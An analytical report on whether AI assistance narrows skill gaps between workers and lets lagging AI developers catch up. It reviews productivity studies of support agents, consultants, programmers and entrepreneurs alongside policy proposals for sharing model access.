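# Whether AI assistance narrows skill gaps and helps lagging AI research teams catch up

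## The question and how a gap is measured

Companies that develop large AI models use them in their own research. Sometimes they use the models as assistants, which suggest text or code to the person doing a task. Increasingly, they use them as agents, which carry out a task over many steps while a person directs and checks them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that within four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

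People disagree about who gains most from AI assistance. One common argument starts from workplace studies, including one of customer-support agents, in which the least experienced workers improved most. By this argument, weaker research teams should also gain more than strong ones, so a developer that trails the field should catch up once it has access to strong models.

This report concerns frontier research, the work of improving the most capable AI models. That work includes choosing ideas, implementing them, running experiments and judging the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop that included AI company staff, divides the work between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write code, watch experiments for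 crashes, fix bugs and collect data. Leading developers are the organisations with the most capable models at a given time, currently Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Lagging developers, such as DeepSeek in China, build similar but less capable models.

### Persons, teams and organisations

The reasoning contains three claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the next.

The claim that AI narrows skill gaps between people has the most support. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which AI closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between participants with more and less education. But the tasks were general, and everyone had the same tool and the same basic introduction to it. Frontier research is specialised, and direct evidence about it is thin. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026)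 notes that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect other parts of the work, such as generating and ranking research ideas.

Applying findings about individuals to teams requires assuming that a lagging team has weaker people. A developer can trail because it started late or has fewer chips, even if its researchers are as good as anyone's. In that case, a tool that mostly helps novices gives it no particular advantage. A team's output also isn't just the sum of its members' output. One person's choice of experiment can determine what fifty others do for a month, and if that choice is poor, faster coding by the fifty mostly produces the wrong result sooner.

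Toner and colleagues note that, besides doing research, a developer must raise money, hire, and buy or rent hardware and then manage it. AI help for researchers directly helps little with these tasks. The workshop also found that companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so a leader may be working with a better tool than any it sells. Whether gains on a task reduce inequality in practice depends on who adopts AI and under what conditions, a caution from the education experiment that applies here too.

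### What governments would be trading

The answer matters to governments because several proposals for international AI agreements would give states access to advanced models in return for joining. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes a bargain in which states that accept safety rules get a share of AI's benefits, similar to "Atoms for Peace", the American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends such sharing as an incentive for states that are not at the forefront of AI.

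How a state gets access to an AI model affects how easily it can lose that access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes that allies jointly build a model, describes two routes. Users in member states could send requests over the internet to a model run by the joint project, or a licensed body in each state could hold the model's weights (its learned parameters) and run it there. A provider can cut off online access at any moment, but recovering weights that another country already holds is much harder.

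The first kind has already failed once, in June 2026, when President Trump ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models and the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users on June 12. Days later, G7 leaders were discussing a scheme for "trusted partners", according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The administration lifted the controls on June 30, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, as Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported. In September the United States and China agreed to a broader "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

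If AI help favours weaker developers, a government that gives out AI access in return for restraint also strengthens the recipient's own research programme. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing certain technologies could narrow the gap between a leading and a lagging state, raise the laggard's chance of winning a race, and so draw it into a race it would otherwise have avoided. If AI help favours stronger developers, or if chips matter far more than AI help, the recipient gets the economic benefits but stays roughly as far behind as before. Access is then safer to give, though the recipient may find the offer less attractive.

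*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, formally models such bargains. In each period, a leader and a laggard both do research. Whoever first reaches "transformative" AI wins a large prize, and some discoveries along the way harm both sides. The leader can offer to share some discoveries if the laggard gives up one kind of technology. Such a deal can hold without an outside enforcer, because the shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to resume racing if the leader cheats. Regular payments of money work less well, because once the leader is far enough ahead it has no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresees this refuses the deal at the start.

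Whether the leader and the laggard can strike a bargain depends on the size of the gap between them. When small advances in AI bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out if the laggard is far enough behind. When small advances bring more benefit and the final prize is large, the laggard must be close enough to force a deal. Under some conditions, a bargain requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large. A government that offers model access would therefore want to know how large the gap is now and whether the offer would widen or narrow it.

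### Ratio, difference and lag

Levelling means that AI help raises weaker performers proportionally more than stronger ones, so the ratio of stronger to weaker performance falls. Widening means that this ratio grows. Gaps are also commonly measured as an absolute difference or a lag in time, and one measure can shrink while another grows.

One worker produces 100 units and another produces 50. If AI raises the first worker's output by 20% and the second's by 30%, they produce 120 and 65. The ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.85, so this is levelling, even though the difference grows from 50 to 55 units. The next table keeps the stronger worker's gain at 20% and varies the weaker worker's.

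| Weaker worker's gain | Outputs with AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 and 55 | 2.18 | 65 |
| 20% | 120 and 60 | 2.00 | 60 |
| 30% | 120 and 65 | 1.85 | 55 |
| 40% | 120 and 70 | 1.71 | 50 |
| 60% | 120 and 80 | 1.50 | 40 |
| 140% | 120 and 120 | 1.00 | 0 |

The ratio of the stronger worker's output to the weaker worker's falls when the weaker worker has the larger percentage gain. The difference in output shrinks only when the weaker worker gains more units. Here that takes a gain of more than 40%, because the stronger worker gains 20% and the weaker worker starts with half the output. If the weaker worker gains between 20% and 40%, one observer can report that AI narrowed the gap and another that AI widened it, from the same data.

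The effect is also weaker for teams than for individuals. If the stronger team has eight workers of the first kind and two of the second, and the weaker team has the opposite mix, they produce 900 and 600 units without AI, a ratio of 1.5. With AI they produce 1,090 and 760, a ratio of 1.43. Because both teams employ some of the people who gain most, the ratio falls by about 4%, compared with 8% for the two individuals. This assumes that a team's output is the sum of its members' output, which favors the levelling argument if the best people's decisions steer everyone else.

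Lag is the time since the leading developer had a model as good as the lagging developer's best one today. Output in the workers' example is a rate, such as units an hour, whereas a model's capability accumulates over years of work. Suppose two developers start level and progress at 100 and 50 units a year, each relying only on its own research. After a year, the slower one is where the faster one was six months earlier. If AI help raises their speeds to 120 and 65, the lag is five and a half months after a year, and eleven months instead of twelve after two years. Levelling has slowed the growth of the lag, but the lag would shrink only if the slower developer began to progress faster than the other.

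In practice, lagging teams also learn from published work, and some use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Either can shorten the lag even if AI assistance does nothing for the team's researchers, so a shrinking lag is by itself weak evidence of levelling. The lag in time also depends on the leader's pace. The same 10-point gap on a benchmark is a six-month lag if the leader has been gaining 20 points a year, and a three-month lag if the leader has been gaining 40.

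Ratios can also mislead on benchmark scales. Tao (2026), in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index for a 2.7% American lead in the Arena ratings as of March 2026. Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. As with chess ratings, the differences between its ratings are meaningful, but the zero point is arbitrary. Ratings of 1,500 and 1,460, for example, would give a lead of 2.7%, and people would prefer the leading model's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 to every rating would reduce the lead to 1.6% without changing how often people prefer that model's answer. The capability gap between two developers is therefore best measured as a difference on a common scale and reported alongside the lag.

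### Catching up, overtaking and keeping the gain

Catching up means the gap shrinks, and overtaking means it changes sign. A gap can shrink for years without changing sign. If an assistant helps novices by giving them what experts already know, it can raise them to the experts' level but no further. Distillation has a similar limit, since the stronger model has to exist first. To overtake, a team needs something the leader lacks, perhaps a better idea or more compute (the computing power available for experiments, training and running models), or the leader has to slow down. Overtaking does happen on particular rankings. According to the figures Tao cites, the top American and Chinese models began trading places in early 2025.

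People can also lose a gain when they stop using AI. The education experiment distinguished people's underlying skill from what they can produce with AI. Participants who used AI intensively tended to do well on the main task, but those who combined it with sustained work of their own did substantially better on a follow-up. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which skilled users check the AI's output and extend their advantage, while less skilled users rely on it too much and lose skill. Under certain conditions, once the AI is good enough, the population in the model can split into clusters of high and low skill. AI could therefore narrow the gap in output this year and still widen the gap in skill a few years later.

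The distinction matters to a lagging developer because it can lose access to the models. When Anthropic's two strongest models were unavailable for eighteen days in June 2026, a team abroad that had built its work around them would have kept whatever its members had learned and any code already written, but lost the speed the models gave it. The distinction also matters for Stafford and Trager's bargain, which depends on the laggard's ability to resume racing. Shared knowledge preserves that ability, but access that the leader can revoke preserves it only to the extent that the gains last after access ends.

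There are three views on how AI assistance affects the gap between AI developers. The first is that it narrows the gap, because it gives weaker people and teams much of what stronger ones already have, so lagging developers with access to strong models will catch up. The second is that it helps experts more, because they pick better problems and catch more of the AI's mistakes. The third is that compute determines which developers lead, regardless of who gains more from AI assistance. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The third view is compatible with either of the others. For example, AI could narrow skill gaps between individual researchers while access to chips still determines which developers lead.

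## The view that AI help lifts weaker workers and teams most

The levelling view holds that AI assistance helps beginners more than experts because it gives beginners something they couldn't have written, while an expert who asks about a familiar problem mostly gets back what they would have written anyway. Earlier computer systems tended to favour skilled workers, because they took over routine tasks and made people who could program or analyse data more valuable. On the levelling view, AI models differ because they can also imitate skills that nobody has written down as rules.

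The most detailed evidence comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Most of them worked in the Philippines. The company gave some of them an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. During chats, it suggested replies and links to technical documents, which workers could use, edit or ignore.

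The company had to introduce the assistant gradually, partly because only two people ran the training sessions, so members of the same team got it at different times. The researchers compared how workers' output changed after they got the assistant with how output changed over the same months among colleagues without it. Managers chose who went first, so this was not a randomised experiment, and they could have distorted the result by sending their weakest staff first. Two checks reduce this concern. The 22 workers the company had picked at random for an earlier pilot showed gains of similar size. Estimates based on when a whole team started, which no individual's performance could easily influence, were larger than the main ones.

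Access to the assistant raised the number of problems a worker solved per hour by 15% on average, from about 2.0 to 2.3. Chats became almost four minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

Nearly all of the gain went to weaker and newer workers. The researchers ranked people by their speed, success rate and customer satisfaction before they got the tool. With it, the lowest fifth solved 36% more problems an hour, while the highest fifth solved no more than before. Among people of similar skill, those with less than a month in the job gained about 0.7 solved problems an hour, while those with more than a year had no measurable gain. New workers who had the assistant from the start solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that took new workers without it eight to ten months to reach.

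After getting the assistant, the most skilled workers solved a slightly smaller share of their chats and got slightly lower satisfaction scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions distracted these workers or tempted them to send an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

The weakest group gained and the strongest did not, so the gap between them narrowed both as a ratio and as a difference. The researchers also checked whether the weakest workers were simply recovering from a bad few months. In the raw data, output rose in all skill groups after AI assistance was introduced, whereas a return to normal alone would have lowered the strongest group's output.

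### How the assistant passes on good practice

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant learned what the best workers did and passed it on to the others. Its supplier trained it on the company's past chats, labelled with how long each took and whether the worker solved the problem. The supplier also marked the chats from workers the company considered top performers. Much of what these workers do well is hard to put in a manual. For instance, they ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which takes time at first but keeps them from fixing the wrong thing. A model can learn such a habit from examples. When it makes suggestions to top performers, it is largely suggesting what they already do.

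Several other findings fit this explanation. Workers who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained close to 25%, against about 10% for those who followed the fewest, although people who follow advice may differ in other ways too. Weaker workers' writing changed more than stronger workers' did. The two groups' chats also became more similar, rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. That is a bigger change than it looks, because a single worker's chats from one month to the next score only about 0.67.

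The assistant also helped people most with the problems they had seen least often. After accounting for how common a problem was across the company, it cut chat times by 15% for those problems and by 10% for the ones they had seen most often. But it saved less time on the problems that were rarest in the company as a whole (11%) than on moderately rare ones (14%), because the tool needed examples to learn from.

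Occasional outages, lasting minutes or hours, let the researchers test whether workers had learned from the software's suggestions or only depended on them. During outages, workers who had used the software for only a month were not much faster than before they got it. After three months, they were faster even without suggestions. The improvement appeared among workers who had followed the advice closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored it.

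If the same holds for AI researchers, a lagging developer that lost access to a model would keep some of the gain. But the outage evidence is much weaker than the rest, because outages were rare and not random, and the estimates are noisy. The outage data also cover only how long chats lasted, so they don't show whether workers solved problems as well as they did with the tool.

### Writers, consultants and programmers

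Studies of general-purpose chatbots, which were not trained on a particular firm's staff, had similar results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, with rewards for good work, and gave a random half of them ChatGPT. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40%, raised quality by 18% and reduced inequality between the workers, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023). Noy told MIT News that people may save less time in real jobs, where they have to check facts and write the prompts.

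*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, using the spring 2023 version of GPT-4. Every consultant first did a task without AI to measure their skill. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in how to prompt it.

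About half of the consultants did 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe, from brainstorming to writing a press release. The researchers had chosen these tasks because GPT-4 could do them well. Consultants with AI completed about 12% more of the tasks, worked about 25% faster and received grades about 32% higher than those without it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* reports that consultants who had scored in the lower half on the first task improved by about 43%, and those in the upper half by about 17%.

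The 43% and 17% gains probably exaggerate how much AI narrowed the gap. They are measured against each group's own earlier grades, and a comparison with similar consultants who had no AI would be better. Some people land in the lower half because they did unusually badly on the first task, and they would have done better the next time anyway. One task was a poor guide to lasting skill in this experiment, since a consultant who scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second.

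The other consultants got a business case designed to mislead GPT-4. They had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the interview notes. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus instruction. Graders who didn't know the right answer still found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones.

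Current models are much better than GPT-4 and might well solve that case. But with any model, a weaker research team that can't tell which tasks are too hard for it may act on a wrong result that reads better than the right one would have.

Programming is closer to what research engineers do. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggested how to continue the code a person was writing. The trials ran in 2022 and 2023 and covered 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Those who used Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review, though the true average increase could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

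Only Microsoft supplied data on experience. Newer employees there raised their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, and longer-serving ones by 8% to 13%. The differences are not statistically significant, so they support levelling less strongly than they appear to. Length of service is also a rough measure of skill, since someone new to Microsoft may have programmed for twenty years. When the researchers instead divided people by how many pull requests they had completed before the trial, the less productive half gained 33% and the more productive half 24%, a difference that could easily be chance.

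The contrast is clearer among everyone Microsoft offered Copilot to, whether or not they used it. Newer employees completed about 15% more pull requests and longer-serving ones about 5% fewer, and the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. But newer employees were also more likely to adopt the tool and keep using it, so the figures reflect both how much Copilot helped its users and how many people used it. Only the first is relevant to whether AI narrows skill gaps, though both matter for a company's total output.

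Walsh reports in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* that the researchers didn't have access to the code itself, so they judged its quality indirectly. After programmers adopted Copilot, reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of code changes, but at Accenture a smaller share of attempts to compile the code succeeded.

### When the best workers lose

The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran a randomised test in which AI help improved the weakest workers' performance but worsened that of the strongest. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that in early 2024 the company gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 customer-support workers for four weeks. All 5,940 had been in the job for less than a year. At the start of each chat, the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. On average, access raised customers'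 ratings by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and customers came back with the same problem as often as before.

The researchers also divided the workers into fifths by their ratings before the test. The table shows how access to the assistant affected each group.

| Earlier ratings | Change in rating | Change in share of dissatisfied customers | Change in chat length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 | −21.5 points | −5.9% |
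| Second fifth | +0.19 | −5.1 points | No clear change |
| Middle fifth | +0.08 | −2.1 points | −2.3% |
| Fourth fifth | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 | +7.0 points | No clear change |

Ni and colleagues think the best-rated workers lost out because the tool disrupted the way they juggled several customers at once. When these workers used it, they spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly, and more customers came back within ten minutes. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't control how people moved between chats. Too much trust in the AI doesn't seem to explain the losses, since the best-rated workers used its suggestions in about 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest-rated.

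The sizes of the effects on ratings also call for some caution. The researchers sorted workers by their ratings and then measured changes in those ratings, so a worker who had been unlucky with customers could land in the lowest fifth and recover without any help. Comparing workers with and without the assistant inside each fifth should correct for this. But the five effects average roughly 0.16, about four times the overall effect, which is hard to explain unless some fifths contributed far more data than others. The shorter chats in the lowest fifth are safer evidence, because the researchers didn't sort workers by chat length.

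The gap between strong and weak workers narrowed partly because strong workers did worse, at Alibaba and, to a small extent, in the American study. A lagging AI developer can't count on this effect to help it catch up, because a leading developer that noticed its best researchers' work getting worse could let them work without the tool. Only the gains among weaker researchers would then remain.

People who work at one firm tend to be fairly alike, because the firm selected them. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* covers a more varied group of 1,174 Argentine adults, who had to diagnose a business problem from several documents and write to their boss about it. With an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the more educated participants' lead fell from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.14.

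Some of the benefit lasted when everyone answered questions without AI immediately afterwards. Less educated participants who had used the assistant scored about 0.17 standard deviations higher than similar people who had not, though they still trailed the more educated users by 0.20. Heavy users did well on the main task even with little effort of their own. This suggests a stronger form of the levelling argument, that the user's skill matters less as AI does more of the task. However, the more educated participants got somewhat more out of the tool by writing more detailed prompts. A smaller group of studies, including one of Kenyan entrepreneurs, finds that AI helps stronger performers more.

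### Trials with only experienced programmers

One well-known trial found that AI made experienced open-source programmers slower. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the trial between February and June 2025 and randomly decided for each task whether the programmers could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to METR's report on a second trial (METR, 2026).

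The second trial began in August 2025, when AI agents were becoming common. It included 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, with a median of ten years' experience, and covered more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks appeared to take less time with AI, by about 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, but both estimates are compatible with no effect.

METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because the trial missed many of the people and tasks for which AI was most useful. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without it. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial's estimate is therefore probably too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150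 to $50 an hour, which may have made people choosier. And some programmers ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR believes that AI was speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say by how much.

The 19% slowdown doesn't show whether AI narrows or widens skill gaps, even if experts working on code they know well should have the least to gain from it. Levelling means that weaker workers gain more than stronger ones, and METR measured only experts. Novices on the same projects might have finished their tasks 30% faster with AI, which would have narrowed the gap, or been slowed down by 40% because they couldn't spot its mistakes, which would have widened it.

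Comparing METR's programmers with Microsoft's newer employees doesn't show whether AI helps weaker programmers more, because the two groups used different tools on different code. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 25% for the programmer who gained most, against about 7% for METR's sample as a whole. But METR recruited experienced people, so this spread doesn't show what a beginner would gain. A trial could test whether AI narrows the skill gap on this kind of work by giving novices and experts the same tasks in the same unfamiliar code, with and without the same AI.

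### From individual workers to research teams

None of these experiments compared research teams, so applying the levelling view to teams requires a further argument. The most plausible one concerns the experts that lagging teams lack.

Suppose a lagging AI developer employs good programmers but nobody who has trained a model on thousands of chips. Its training runs keep crashing, and the staff spend three weeks finding out why. A leading developer has an engineer who has seen the same crash before and fixes it in an afternoon. A model trained on published papers, open-source code, hardware manuals and public bug reports might suggest the right fix to either team. That would save the leading developer a few hours and the lagging one most of three weeks.

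The closest evidence for this is that the support workers gained most on problems they had rarely seen. A research team might gain even more than an individual, because one missing skill can hold up everybody else. If nobody can keep the training runs going, the people who prepare the data and analyse the results have to wait. A lagging developer that is hiring quickly would also benefit if AI shortens the time new staff take to become useful. It did so in the support centre, where two months with the assistant were worth more than six without it.

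AI agents could strengthen the argument. Most of the workplace studies tested assistants that helped workers do the job themselves. If an agent writes the code, runs it and fixes the errors, two teams with the same agent might produce similar code even if one has much better programmers. This would apply only to work that the agent can do reliably and that the weaker team can specify and check.

The workplace results give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Taken at face value, the gains in the American support centre reduce the ratio of the strongest fifth's output to the weakest fifth's by about 26%. The consultants' gains of 43% and 17% reduce the ratio between their stronger and weaker groups by about 18%, and the 39% and 13% increases in pull requests at Microsoft imply a reduction of about 19%. If a leading developer's engineers got 1.5 times as much done as a lagging developer's,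 reductions of this size would lower that ratio to between 1.1 and 1.25.

That calculation is generous because it counts everyone at the lagging developer as a novice and everyone at the leading one as an expert, and it doesn't account for the doubts about the consultants' and programmers' figures. It also covers only how much engineering gets done, not the choice of ideas.

### Know-how that leading labs keep secret

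The main objection is that the support tool could spread the best workers' habits because its supplier had trained it on the company's recordings of their chats. Alibaba's assistant also learned from the company's own service chats. Leading AI developers keep much of their practice secret, such as how they prepare training data and which promising ideas failed. A lagging developer's assistant has had no chance to learn those secrets, so it can't pass them on. The secrets may account for a large part of the remaining lead, because every competitor can already read what is public.

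The same mechanism could even work in the leader's favour. A leading developer could train a model on its own researchers' code, experiments and discussions and use it only internally. Its newer staff would then perform more like its best ones, which would narrow skill gaps inside the company but also make it more productive and so increase its lead. Similarly, the assistant in the support study narrowed the gaps between colleagues and gave their employer an advantage over any competitor that lacked such a tool.

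The best reply is that much engineering skill is public, and AI seems to help weaker workers even when it is trained only on public sources. Cui and colleagues note that Copilot was trained on a large amount of public code from GitHub. Microsoft's newer programmers still appear to have gained more from it than their colleagues, though that evidence is statistically weak. The writers, the consultants and the Argentine participants all used general-purpose models, and in each case the weaker performers seem to have gained most. So levelling doesn't depend on training the tool on the work of the firm's own experts.

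Public knowledge can be hard to use without experience. The fix for a crash may be in a four-year-old bug report, but a team has to know what to search for and recognise the answer when it appears. An expert can do that quickly. If a model can do it for everyone else, public knowledge that used to benefit mainly experienced teams becomes useful to inexperienced ones as well. A lot of research engineering relies on this kind of knowledge, including writing data-processing code, fixing bugs and getting standard methods to run on new hardware.

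The reply doesn't cover everything that separates a leader from its followers. The support tool was less useful for the rarest problems, probably because it had few examples to learn from. The newest problems in frontier research have few or no public examples, so a lagging team would need a model that can work out the answers without them, or would have to repeat the experiments the leader has run in secret.

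Good examples for AI tools to learn from may also become scarcer. In the support centre, the best workers followed more of the suggestions over time, even though the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that future versions of the tool will then have fewer original solutions to learn from. A lagging AI developer faces a similar risk if the leaders publish less, because its models could be well trained in the methods of a few years ago but hardly at all in current ones.

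## The view that AI help rewards those who already know more

The argument that AI assistance widens skill gaps starts from the work it leaves to users, who still have to decide what to ask for, describe it precisely, and judge whether the answer is right. People who know more do these things better, so they get more out of the same tool.

Suppose an agent reports that a new way of training lowers a model's error by 2%. An experienced researcher would ask whether the agent had tuned the old method as carefully as the new one, because a poorly tuned old method makes almost any new one look better. A less experienced researcher might pass the result on without checking, and the team might spend two weeks building on an improvement that doesn't exist.

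A hypothetical example shows how much checking can matter. An expert can do four analyses a week by hand and a novice two. Both then get an agent that produces twenty a week, five of which are wrong. The expert catches four of the five and the novice catches one. If every wrong analysis that slips through cancels out the value of three right ones, the expert is left with the equivalent of twelve good analyses (15 − 3) and the novice with three (15 − 12). Both are better off, but the expert's output has gone from twice the novice's to four times. Both got the same fifteen right analyses from the agent, so the difference comes entirely from checking.

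Framing has a similar effect. If a third of the novice's questions weren't worth asking, even correct answers to those questions are useless.

### Experienced programmers gained more in open-source code

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found this pattern among programmers. They collected more than 30 million contributions that 160,097 people made between 2019 and 2024 to open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Most code there isn't labeled as written by a person or an AI, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell which.

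The classifier's examples of human code were functions (short, self-contained blocks of code), mostly from 2018, before capable AI models were available. To produce the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English and a second wrote a new function from the description. The two versions do roughly the same thing, so the classifier had to learn differences in style rather than subject. Given one new function of each kind, it correctly identifies the AI-written one about 96% of the time.

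AI wrote about 29% of Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024, according to the classifier's estimate. Newcomers to GitHub used it for 37% of their code, and the most experienced programmers used it for 27%. The researchers compared each American programmer's output at different levels of AI use. An increase from no AI use to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits (saved sets of code changes).

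Experienced programmers accounted for the whole gain. The same increase in AI use was associated with 6.2% more commits among them, but no statistically significant change among people early in their careers, even though beginners used AI more. Only the experienced group also began to use more new combinations of software libraries, a sign that they were moving into unfamiliar kinds of work. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced programmers understand the AI's code and spot its mistakes faster.

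In an earlier version of the paper, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) argued from usage alone that AI should narrow the gap in output between junior and senior programmers, other things being equal, because beginners used it more. When they estimated the gains separately by experience, they found the opposite. So figures on who uses AI most are poor evidence about who benefits most.

The study is observational, because programmers decided for themselves when to use AI. Comparing people with themselves rules out the possibility that AI users were already more productive, and adjusting for the calendar quarter rules out trends that affected everyone. But neither step accounts for changes in one person's life. For example, a new project could lead a senior engineer to write more code and try a new tool in the same month. The researchers checked that the classifier's false alarms in the years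 before AI coding tools didn't predict output, but that doesn't address this problem.

The split by experience may understate beginners' gains. Classifier errors push the estimated gains towards zero, and would do so more for beginners if the classifier mislabels their code more often. Commit counts also measure quantity, so a beginner who used AI to write better code at the same pace would show no improvement.

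The result conflicts with the randomised trial at Microsoft, which is better evidence of cause but found only a statistically weak advantage for newer employees. Even if the result is correct, a 6.2% gain for experienced programmers and none for inexperienced ones raises the ratio between the two groups by only about 6%, much less than the reductions of 18% to 26% that the workplace studies imply. The data also stop in December 2024, before coding agents came into wide use.

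### What expertise adds to a coding agent

As agents do more of the work, what the user asks for matters more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

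A Claude model read the transcripts and rated each user's expertise at the task on five levels, from novice to expert. It considered how precisely users gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. The rating doesn't depend on job title, so an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce counts as an expert.

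The model also classified whether people achieved their goals. A success counted as verified only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests or code saved to the project. The table compares sessions of the same kind, month and estimated value. A session "hit trouble" if the transcript showed clear signs of failure, such as errors or a frustrated user.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediates to experts |
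|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A novice's instruction typically led to about five actions by the agent and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about twelve actions and 3,200 words. Part of this difference is because experts do different tasks. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, Anthropic found that each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40% more actions and 60% more output.

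Experts' verified success rate was twice that of novices, but this doesn't show that AI widened the gap, because Anthropic has no comparable sessions without AI and can't tell how much each group gained. Suppose novices would have succeeded at 3% of these tasks on their own and experts at 25%. The agent would then have multiplied the novices' rate by five and the experts' by only 1.3, narrowing the gap even though experts still do better.

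The model's rating method may also exaggerate the difference. People who ask for tests look more expert, and those tests also provide the evidence for a verified success. When a session goes smoothly, the agent has little reason to correct the user, which also makes the user look more expert. Partial success depends less on such evidence, and on that measure novices are much closer to everyone else.

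Other results from the same sessions suggest that AI help narrows skill gaps. Most of the benefit of expertise comes from moving from novice to intermediate. Above that level, verified success rises only from about 28% to 33%. A background in programming also matters little. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than programmers. They may be good at delegating, or they may just be more likely to tell the agent that they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

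Few engineers at a lagging AI developer are novices. If they are intermediates and the leader's engineers are experts, then based on these figures the leader's engineers would succeed about 1.2 times as often with the same agent. They would probably have some advantage without the agent too, so it could widen the gap very little or even narrow it.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and its two main conclusions, that professionals' knowledge still counts and that everyone else can produce software, are both good for sales. The company also doesn't know whether people later used the code from these sessions.

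### Choosing which advice to follow

A five-month experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya provides better evidence of cause. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave randomly chosen owners access to an assistant built on GPT-4 and compared their revenues and profits with those of owners without access.

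The assistant had no significant effect on average. Businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Taken at face value, these changes raise the ratio of the stronger group's performance to the weaker group's by about 28%. The gap therefore widened by an amount in the same range as it narrowed in the workplace studies.

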